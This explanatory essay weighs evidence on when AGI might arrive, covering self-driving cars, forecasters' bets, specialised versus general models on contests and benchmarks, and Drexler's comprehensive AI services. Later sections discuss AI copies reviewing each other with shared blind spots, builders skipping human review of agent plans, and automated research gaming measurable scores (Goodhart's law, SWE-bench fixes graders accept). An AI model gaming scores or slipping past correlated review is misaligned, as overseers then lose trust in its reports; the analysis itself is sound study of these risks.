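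Someone might start with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and think that slow progress on self-driving was 95% likely if AGI won't arrive by then. If they think the slow progress was 50% likely given AGI by 2035, it should lower their forecast from 30% to about 18%. If they think it was 90% likely, their forecast should fall only to about 29%. Which estimate is more reasonable depends on why progress on self-driving has been slow.

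Self-driving cars may lack some part of human intelligence. In November 2025 Brooks was taking a delivery on a steep San Francisco street when an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past the truck, which had a nine-foot load sticking out. He walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks in its subtitle how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo. If a teenager practises for 50 hours at 25 miles an hour, Waymo would need 12.5 million miles at that ratio.

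But the teenager also has sixteen years' experience of how people and objects behave. If progress on self-driving cars has been slow because they lack this background, AGI needs it too, and Bouchard's argument is good. This explanation was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because general-purpose models pick up much of this background in pre-training, though cars still have to use it within a fraction of a second.

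Seeing and reacting may also be much harder than they feel. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Machines struggle with things that people do without thinking, because evolution had a very long time to perfect those skills. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks driving could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist. If so, slow progress on cars is a reason to expect slow progress on household robots, but is little evidence about office work. A commenter on Brooks's essay quoted a more optimistic view from Jeff Schneider, a robotics professor who had worked on Uber's cars. Schneider thought the main difficulty was collecting examples of rare events, because a driving program gets constant feedback and has to look only a few seconds ahead.

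Kokotajlo thinks the car's onboard computer is a more important constraint. He estimated that a network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%. A computer that draws 36 watts uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, or about 0.65% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. At ten times the power it would use 6.5%, and at a hundred times 65%. Developers of language models, by contrast, can buy more chips for their data centres, and he thinks roughly half of past progress in AI came from increases in computing power. Running the driving model in a data centre would be difficult because the car would depend on a radio link and large models are slow. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 134 metres in the ten seconds a large model might take to respond.

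If this were the main obstacle, it would hardly count against AGI. But Bouchard had a good reply. He wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of a car with chips and see whether that worked. A prototype doesn't have to be affordable, and as of January 2026 no company claimed to have a Level 5 car at any price.

Driving also has an unusually high safety threshold, because a robotaxi's mistake can kill someone, whereas a programmer can correct a bug and a chatbot's owner can apologise. Kokotajlo suggests that robotaxis would probably already be in service if cars and people bounced off each other unharmed, as in a video game. A car also cannot learn by crashing. Tesla has many recordings of customers taking over from the software, but customers often do so because they are nervous, so the recordings are a poor guide to which manoeuvres were dangerous. A commenter on Bouchard's essay described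 the general point as a difference between average and worst-case performance. Scientists, for example, are often wrong, but what they get right is still very valuable.

On this explanation, AGI could transform research and office work well before cars can go everywhere, but it would have more trouble with surgery. Some office jobs also leave less room for error than they seem to. One commenter on *AGI is easier than robotaxis* argued that employers pay people largely to handle rare, undocumented cases, and that a customer service program has to be very good at recognising when to pass a problem on.

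The remaining possible explanation for the slow spread of self-driving cars is the law. A company that replaces the driver takes on the driver's liability and needs permission to operate, whereas Kokotajlo observed that in 2023 nobody even had to report building an AGI. One of Bouchard's commenters claimed that the barriers to wider use were entirely political and regulatory, and likened remote help for a driverless car to calling a breakdown service. Another replied that, according to the New York Times, workers at Cruise had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said this was how often the cars asked for help, but did not say how often they got it. Regulation does slow expansion without affecting how hard intelligence is to build, but at least some of the delay is technical. Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pulled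 back from freeway driving in May 2026 because of safety incidents, months before California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

The safety threshold and the long tail of rare events together explain the evidence best, including how self-driving cars can be safer than the average driver in cities where they already operate and still take years to spread. Computing and law can't explain why nobody has even an expensive Level 5 prototype. Some missing intelligence probably does contribute, as Brooks's encounter suggests, so Bouchard's question should lower a forecast for AGI somewhat, but far less than Brooks's argument would.

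### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the probability at 60%, which gave him an expected gain of 20 cents for each dollar staked. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. By the deadline only Phoenix clearly qualified, so he lost. The bets were all on nearly the same event, so they amount to a single wrong forecast.

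Looking back, he thought that 30–40% would have been a better estimate in 2016 and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His new median forecast was two and a half years until the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. This was nearly right, since Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced a tenth metropolitan area about two years and seven months later, although riders in the four newest ones needed an invitation. One of the ten, Orlando, is not among the fifty largest cities, but Waymo's *Service areas* now includes Nashville, which is.

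The lost bets led Christiano to lower his forecast for AI only a little. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He had learned that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is bigger than it looks from outside, and he expected to see it throughout machine learning. But he thought it was a mistake to generalise about reliability from driving, because drivers have to make a long series of snap judgements, while software engineers can test their work.

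People working on self-driving cars had told him that even 30% was too high for his ten-city forecast, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low for AGI by 2033. A small revision was the right response to one missed date in one industry. If anything, progress in general-purpose models since then makes his 30% for AGI look cautious.

### Brooks in 2026

Brooks has tracked a set of dated predictions every year since January 2018. In his January 2026 scorecard, he argues that companies have changed what "self-driving" means. It used to mean that the car needed no further human input. Today's taxis rely on remote staff, so he rates them somewhat below a true Level 4. He also reviews twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. None of the eighteen that had come due was correct.

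Brooks was too pessimistic in one prediction, that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service felt like that eight years early, apart from the humans in the loop and some awkward drop-offs. By mid-2026 he had relaxed his test to accept services with remote operators, but he still expected fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities to have one before 2028. He will almost certainly be right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027, and in February it was laying the groundwork for only a little over twenty.

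The relaxed test creates a problem for the lower bound, however. If a Waymo taxi counts as a self-driving car, machines passed the bound years ago, so it no longer rules out AGI soon. If only Level 5 counts, the bound still applies, but Brooks then needs a forecast for Level 5, and Urmson's 30 to 50 years probably wasn't one.

### Mathematics before driving

General-purpose models have proved famous conjectures since 2019, but no car can yet go wherever an ordinary driver can. A machine can therefore do hard intellectual work without first learning to drive. In 2019 it was natural to expect driving to come first, because most adults can drive and research mathematics seems much harder. Brooks's first step still holds, because it concerns what a finished general intelligence includes, regardless of the order in which it gains those abilities. A strict definition of AGI requires a machine that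 can drive, or can learn to about as readily as a person does.

This makes the lower bound much less useful. People mostly want a date for AGI because they expect it to automate research or replace large numbers of workers, and a system could do a lot of that without being able to drive. Kokotajlo thought the most likely route was for AI to take over AI research first, since none of the tasks involved seemed to him harder than driving safely, though he wasn't sure about inventing new concepts. The improved AI could then solve self-driving, if its owners thought that worth doing.

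He framed the question as a race between robotaxis and AGI. Robotaxis would win if they gave a million rides a day without a human monitoring them, ready to take over. AGI would win if it outperformed the best remote workers at everything important. Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is a fourteenth of his threshold. General-purpose models still do much office work less well than ordinary employees.

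## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Kokotajlo's race between robotaxis and AGI compares systems that do different work. Giving a specialised system and a general-purpose one the same task tests more directly whether specialising helps. But "specialised" can describe two kinds of system. Stockfish is narrow in the strict sense because it can only play chess. A language model trained further on medical text is a general-purpose model with a speciality, since it can still write a cover letter.

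### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest in which school students solve hard programming problems. Each problem is divided into subtasks that earn points separately, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a system it had specialised for the contest. OpenAI later gave that year's six problems to o3, a more general model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two systems.

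OpenAI built o1-ioi from its general reasoning model o1. Engineers gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed a strategy for the contest:

1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes random test inputs, and the software groups together programs that give the same outputs on all of them. Correct programs agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.
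3. The software ranks the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submits the best program from the top group for each subtask, starting with the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection strategy added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal mark of about 360. The model could evidently write good enough programs, but the strategy often failed to select them.

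o3 scored 396 with the normal 50 submissions. It wrote only 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During reinforcement learning, o3 had also developed a way of checking its own work. When a solution is hard to verify, it writes a second program that is slow but simple, then checks that both programs give the same answers on small inputs.

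OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a website that ranks competitive programmers on a scale like the one for chess players.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| the same, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2,092 |
| the same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialising o1 raised its score by 541 points, while moving from o1 to o3 raised it by 1,051. But o3 was a newer model with much more training, so its higher score doesn't show that generality itself is an advantage. A version of o3 with its own contest strategy might have scored higher still.

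According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, without training a special model for the contest. The best of them had also done well at that year's mathematics olympiad.

Specialising still helps weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a strategy much like o1-ioi's to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model whose score rose from 130 to 291 with specialised training, then to 468, above the gold-medal mark of 438.3, with five rounds of refining its answers. The first two scores are for single attempts, so part of the final increase comes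 from being allowed 50 submissions.

### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that the company's two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the 2024 problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

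*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. A version of Gemini first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and it trained on the proofs that Lean accepted to prepare for harder ones. During the olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those until it found a full solution. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a program that works out geometric consequences by fixed rules, solved its one problem in 19 seconds.

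People had to translate the contest problems into formal language by hand for the two systems. Some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language from start to finish. It solved five problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model also reached the gold-medal standard, but OpenAI tested it outside the official competition (Axios, 2025, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*). *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025) describes both as general-purpose reasoning models.

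Solving one extra problem, on a different year's paper, is weak evidence that the general models were better. The stronger evidence is that they no longer needed human translators or days of computing. But Google's entry was less general than the label suggests. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the team gave it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that by July 2026 a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had achieved a perfect score, the first by any AI.

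Specialised provers haven't disappeared. The start-up Axiom built AxiomProver to write proofs in Lean. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, eight of them within the exam time. The company told Axios that five leading journals have accepted articles containing its proofs (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Referees don't have to check each step of a proof in Lean, though somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. General-purpose models now offer this advantage too, because they can write proofs in Lean and use its feedback to correct them.

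### Language models tuned for one field

Many companies and universities train a general model further on material from one field, hoping it will beat models without that training. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question shows a spectrum, a microscope image or a photograph of a gel and asks what a scientist can conclude from it.

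The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-range general models but far below the leaders.

Han and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Some of the general models ran with extra thinking time. All four specialised models belong to one family, so weaknesses in one developer's methods could explain much of the gap. Size alone probably can't explain the gap, because one of the four, Intern-S1 Pro, has about a trillion weights.

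The results are closer in education. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two specialised for education, InnoSpark-235B and a version of it with extra safety training. The table gives averages out of 100, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Part of the test | Seven general models | Two education models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 82.8 |
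| Basic teaching, such as explaining and tutoring | 89.1 | 87.4 |
| Educational judgement | 72.8 | 65.6 |

The education models led neither of the two teaching sections. They were 17 points behind in general ability but less than two behind in basic teaching, so their special training may have made up for much of a weaker starting point. The evidence is thin, because the basic teaching section had only 45 items and Jiang and colleagues did not test the model InnoSpark was built from. They report that general models matched or passed the education models' scores within months of their release, through ordinary updates.

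Medicine seems to follow the same pattern. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which general-purpose language models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. A hospital choosing a tool today can use that result directly. It is weaker evidence about whether medical training helps, because the general models may have been larger and newer.

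### Models of the same size and age

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, tested 17 models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They concluded that the general models did better than the medical ones, but the two groups were badly matched. The medical group included a tool for simplifying text and another for picking out medical names, neither of which could take most of the tests. The comparison between Meta's Llama 3 and a medical version of it is much more informative, because comparing a model with a specialised version of itself removes most of the effect of size and age.

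In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) made a similar comparison with the next version of Llama. They asked each model to pick the right definition of a medical term, then to judge whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon.

| Test | General version | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: medical entrance exam questions | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3: US medical licensing questions | 59.7% | 57.2% |
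| Llama 3: questions on research abstracts | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1: defining medical terms | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1: spotting jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The general model scored higher in every comparison, although some of the differences are too small to mean much. The clearest difference was in spotting jargon, where guessing would score 50%. The medical model got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had called an ordinary word jargon. Keng and Sun traced the answers to individual parts of each network and found that the two models mostly relied on the same parts. The medical training seems to have made the network rely more on signals that a word is technical, without adding much knowledge.

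These are small models, and badly chosen training can make any model worse. OpenAI's extra training on programming improved o1, and the contest model that started at 130 points more than doubled its score through training alone. In both cases a computer could run the model's programs and check whether they worked, but training on medical texts has no similar check for when the model draws a wrong conclusion from them.

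### Where specialised systems stay ahead

The difference between specialised and general systems is clearest in chess. Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, is rated above 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales come from separate groups of players, so the gap is approximate. In August 2025 o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models, and Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3's rating was about 1,200. That estimate is old, and newer models are probably much stronger.

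Language models would have trouble matching Stockfish by thinking in words. A model that needs ten tokens to describe a position and writes 200 tokens a second examines 20 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

Weather forecasting shows how much the form of the data matters. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the world into a grid of about a million points and uses 227 measurements at each, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights. It takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next. Repeating this 40 times produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records and beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

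It outperformed a physics simulation, not a general-purpose AI model. But a language model could hardly match it by writing out a forecast in the same detail, because each six-hour step contains about 236 million numbers and the full ten-day forecast contains more than nine billion.

AlphaFold has a similar advantage because it learned from measured protein structures. Language models have trained on many papers about proteins, but those papers rarely list the position of every atom. A researcher who needs a new protein's shape normally runs AlphaFold or a similar program, even if they use a chatbot for the rest of the project.

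Specialised models can also outperform general ones at classifying text. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared two models that label terrorist attacks by type. One was ConfliBERT, pre-trained on texts about armed conflict, and the other was ModernBERT, a general model that Meher fine-tuned on about 170,000 labelled attacks. ConfliBERT was right 79.3% of the time and ModernBERT 75.5%. They were almost equal on bombings and kidnappings, and ConfliBERT's advantage was largest for rare types such as hijackings.

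Meher expects the benefit of specialised pre-training to shrink. The original BERT, a general model from 2018, was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, while ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion. A collection that large already contains plenty of news reports and research about conflict, so pre-training on a specialised collection adds less.

### A specialist in choosing answers

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is specialised in a different way. It covers many subjects but can't write an answer, so it chooses from up to 255 options and gives a probability for each. In *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested it against 19 language models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares Jev with the best of the 19 on each test.

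| Test | Jev | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2% | 95.3% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 75.0% | 94.4% |

Jev's two wins are very narrow, and each comes from a single run. The set-up may also have lowered some rivals' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 70.2% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, while the much older GPT-4o scored 87.1%. The comparison did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

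The losses are easier to interpret. On MathQA, Jev came last, behind even small models that it beat comfortably on every test outside mathematics. A language model can write out the steps of a calculation before it answers, while Jev cannot write and has to choose an answer at once. This is a serious disadvantage on questions that take several steps to work out, but it matters little on questions that depend on knowing a fact.

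### Why some leads last

Many of these results fit a simple model. Suppose the best general models score g(t) on some task at time t, and specialising a model adds b points. A specialised model built at time t₀ stays ahead only while

g(t) < g(t₀) + b

If a specialised model leads by b points and general models improve by r points a year, the lead lasts b/r years. On Codeforces, o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for competitive programming, led o1 by 541 points, and general models gained 1,051 points between o1 and o3. At a steady pace, general models would have caught up with o1-ioi about halfway between o1 and o3. The developer of a specialised model can start again from the newest general model, but then has to repeat the specialisation.

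A language model tuned on text from one field has a small, sometimes negative, b and a large r, so it is usually out of date soon. GraphCast and Stockfish are in a much better position. Their r is small because training a language model on more text does little to help it calculate the weather at a million places or search 60 million chess positions a second.

A specialised system with its own data, network design or search can still lose its lead. AlphaProof had its own training data and search, and general models overtook it within a year. Olympiad problems and their solutions can be written in words, so a language model could reach the same answers by a different method. A specialised system is most likely to keep its lead when the work involves something that is hard to handle with text and step-by-step reasoning, such as enormous grids of numbers or very fast decisions.

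Jiang and colleagues argue instead that specialisation has lasted best where results can be checked by a computer or against a standard answer, as in competition mathematics and programming. They may be right about the size of the initial gain from specialisation. But developers of general models train on the same checkable problems, and general models caught up fastest in mathematics and programming.

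Driving is more like weather forecasting than like solving olympiad problems, because its input is mostly sensor readings. A driving system must also respond in time to avoid a collision, so written reasoning doesn't help if it delays the response too long. A purpose-built driving system therefore has a better chance of keeping its lead than a tutoring or medical model does, even if its developers borrow parts from general models, as Waymo has.

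### General models that use specialised ones

A general model doesn't have to beat a specialised system if it can use one. The developer tells the model what each available tool does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context window, and the model continues from there. For example, if a user asked for help with a chess opening, the model could get moves from Stockfish and use them in its explanation.

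ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant published in 2024, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for jobs such as planning how to make a molecule and checking whether it was dangerous. AlphaProof also depended on a general model, since Gemini translated its training problems into Lean. Sometimes the general model makes its own tool. In programming contests, o3 writes slow programs to check its answers, and each is a small specialised system that it needs for only one problem.

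Using tools well is a skill in itself. Han and colleagues gave eleven models a web search tool, and ten of them could also run code to measure features of an image. All eleven scored higher with tools than without. Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%, but Gemini 4 Argon, which had search but no code tool, improved only from 54.9% to 56.1%.

The team attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 answers that changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 3.7 percentage points across all eleven models. Almost half of the new mistakes came from combining the tool's output badly with the original evidence. A model might look up what a chemical usually does and then ignore an experiment in which the chemical did something else. A more accurate tool wouldn't prevent that mistake, because the model misapplied correct information.

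The specialised system can also answer first. Li and colleagues plan to study whether Jev's probabilities can show when to hand a question to a reasoning model. A company might accept Jev's choice when it gives one option a probability above 95%, and send the other questions to the slower model. This would work only if Jev is right about 95% of the time when it gives that probability. Its answers also depend on how a question presents the options, which may be why it scored 89.3% on one common-sense test in this study and 95.5% in another.

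## Whether many narrow services could take the place of a general system

In 2019, Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that enough services working together could do everything people want from a general intelligence. He called this proposal comprehensive AI services. A company that sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another already runs a small system of services.

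A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a stated task with limited time and resources, then stops. Its knowledge can still be very broad. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and engineering, but would use that knowledge only to translate. Services are therefore narrow in what they do, which is a less strict requirement than training each system for a single task.

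### Services that build services

The argument has five steps.

1. AI can take over human tasks a piece at a time.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training methods and running tests.
3. AI will therefore take over AI research a piece at a time, and each improvement will speed up later ones.
4. One result will be a service that develops other services. When a customer needs something no existing service can do, it will train a new system or assemble one from existing parts.
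5. The services will eventually cover nearly every task, so the collection will be generally intelligent even if no member of it is.

As early evidence, Drexler cited 2017 research in which programs searched for better network designs and better versions of gradient descent. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected that to continue for some time.

In Drexler's account, AI advances through improvements to the research process, whereas older accounts of runaway progress imagined a single agent rewriting itself. Each finished product stays fixed, so developers can test it before release. They can also pool experience, as when a fleet of driverless cars sends its recordings to one centre, which trains the next version for all of them.

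The collection also needs a way to send each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggested describing tasks and services by vectors, which are lists of numbers like those inside a neural network. One measure of how well a task q matches a service k is the cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a request to translate a contract has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), a legal translation service has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a chess service has (0, 0, 1). The request's similarity is 0.96 to the translation service and 0 to the chess service, so it goes to the translation service. If no service is similar enough, the request goes to the service that develops new services.

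### Designing a product

Drexler used engineering design as a worked example. For a customer who wants a folding ramp that one person can carry and that gets a wheelchair up two steps, his sequence of services might go as follows.

1. A conversation service discusses the request, looks at the customer's sketches and writes an informal description.
2. A specification service turns the description into measurements. Two 18-centimetre steps make a rise of 36 centimetres, so a slope of 1 in 12 needs a ramp 4.3 metres long. That would be heavy, so the service asks whether somebody will push the chair. If so, a slope of 1 in 8 might do, and the ramp could be 2.9 metres long.
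3. A design service proposes hundreds of ramps. Other services simulate how far each one bends under load and score it for weight, cost and things the customer never thought to mention, such as hinges that trap fingers.
4. Separate critics look for faults, and the customer chooses among the best designs.
5. A library stores useful parts, such as a good hinge, for later projects.
6. Reports from users go to the services that design the next version and to those that improve the design tools.

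Human engineers divide the work in a similar way. Drexler argued that a general agent would have to do all the same work internally, where nobody could inspect the stages. He expected real services to be even more specialised, because designing a microchip has little in common with designing an aircraft. He also thought human oversight would add value, since the purpose of a design is to give people what they want.

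Linking the services is the difficult part. The specification service needs some knowledge of aluminium, doorsteps and tired carers to determine that its question is worth asking. If every service needs that much general understanding, it isn't obvious why a company would build them separately.

### Why critics expected general systems to win

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, develops this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). While writing the essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays. Training might find a good division by itself, but people might understand the resulting parts no better than they understand the lobes of a brain.

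Drexler cited a 2017 translation network in which a managing component chose a few small "experts" from a pool of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them. He took this as a sign that intelligent systems naturally divide labour. The example supports Ngo's view equally well, because this unplanned division appeared inside one network.

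Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, building them once is cheaper, and a system that picks up new tasks quickly saves the cost of retraining. A service that coordinates others through a long project needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan, so it may itself be a general agent. Companies would also have a reason to remove people, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice is an unnecessary expense. Drexler agreed that a merged system with a goal like "maximise shareholder value" would be dangerous.

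In a widely read summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, added a commercial objection. He expected separate services to come first for any given task, because they need less computing power. Once there was enough data and computing power, an integrated system trained as a whole would replace them, as had already happened in image recognition and language processing. Drexler replied by email that general agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people forget the machinery inside them.

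In the comments on that summary, Wei Dai doubted that services would stay ahead of agents for long. Somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give the pair internet access and have something close to a general agent. Shah answered that people could at least read the plan before anyone carried it out. But Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry, who would skip that step.

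Ngo and Shah both accepted that services would come first. Ngo gave the example of a system that learned to imitate lawyers by training on court documents. But developers trained general language models before most specialised services of that kind existed, and companies now adapt those models to legal work. The critics were right about the advantages of shared training, but these arrived sooner than they expected. Another commenter on Shah's summary came closer to what happened, describing one language model that served several products and learned from the errors of all of them. Shah worried that people would find the shared network harder to interpret.

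### Drexler's second look

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had imagined a specialised system behind each service, but acknowledged that language models had shown how a single technology could provide many of them. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be far more complex than a collection of services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's reply to Drexler, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, likewise found GPT-4 more unified than Drexler's writing had suggested. Drexler still saw no good reason to build powerful unified agents, but thought people probably would.

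Drexler kept the rest of the model by separating what a system can do from the job it has. A company can use extra training and prompts to limit a general model to one role, so generality makes specialisation easier. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people direct, and cites the spread of systems with many components as evidence. He thinks people expect an intelligent machine to care about its own survival because every intelligence they have known evolved, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* treats this rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking.

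Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one independent agent. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such services. Whether Drexler deserves the credit depends on whether his forecast was about how people would organise AI or what they would build it from.

### Teams of copies

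A modern team of AI agents resembles the ramp project. When a user asks for a program, a lead agent writes a plan and divides up the work. Ordinary software starts more agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. One might write the database code while another looks for security holes, and the lead agent sends back anything that fails its tests. In many teams, however, all the agents are copies of one general model, with the same weights but different prompts, tools and files.

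| Drexler's model in 2019 | Typical agent team in 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| A service does a bounded task, then stops | An agent gets an assignment and stops when it is done | well, though assignments are getting longer |
| Trained systems stay fixed during use | Weights normally stay fixed, and agents save notes | well |
| Different systems do different jobs | Copies of one general model do most jobs, often with specialised tools | poorly |
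| Independent services check each other | Copies check each other | partly |
| AI takes over AI research in pieces, with human guidance | Agents do well-defined research tasks, and people set priorities | well |

Using copies of one model matters most when agents check each other's work. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of faults. If they are copies, and half of the faults each one misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 5%, or fifty times as many. Drexler considered diversity among systems essential for this reason. A different prompt gives a copy a new role but may leave the blind spot in place, so a team that mixes models from several developers is closer to the diversity he had in mind.

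Drexler largely foresaw that people would divide AI work among many specialised services, but he was largely wrong to expect them to build those services from narrow systems. That mistake is the more important point for the order in which systems arrive, because a developer has to train a general model before anyone can assign roles to its copies. The success of agent teams is therefore no evidence that narrow systems come first.

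### Whether automated research can reach every field

Drexler's fourth step requires a service that can develop any other service. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a service could do this from inside a data centre. Reed disputes the forecast that superintelligence in every field will soon follow once AI automates its own research.

Reed's first premise is that a system gets good at most tasks only by practising them. Practice requires a supply of problems and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming provides both, because the work is text that a computer can run. For most other work, he argues, the available text only describes the task. Learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. A model can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly, because its training rewarded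 advice that looks good.

Reed finds the same pattern in how developers improve their models. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and is meant to fix a single observed failure. Reed doubts that this kind of process will lead to general ability just because AI starts doing the engineering.

Measurable goals come into the argument because an automated research system has to decide which changes to keep. Suppose it gives each change a score M = V + e, where V is the true improvement and e is an error in the measurement. If V and e are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true improvement is

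E[V | M] = M × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

where σ_V² and σ_e² are the variances, which measure how widely V and e are spread. If the two are equal, half of an apparent gain is real. If the error has nine times the variance, only a tenth is.

Random error of this kind slows progress but does not stop it. Reed's conclusion, however, requires changes that reliably raise the score without improving the skill. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find such changes. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce acceptable fixes for little more than 40% of the problems.

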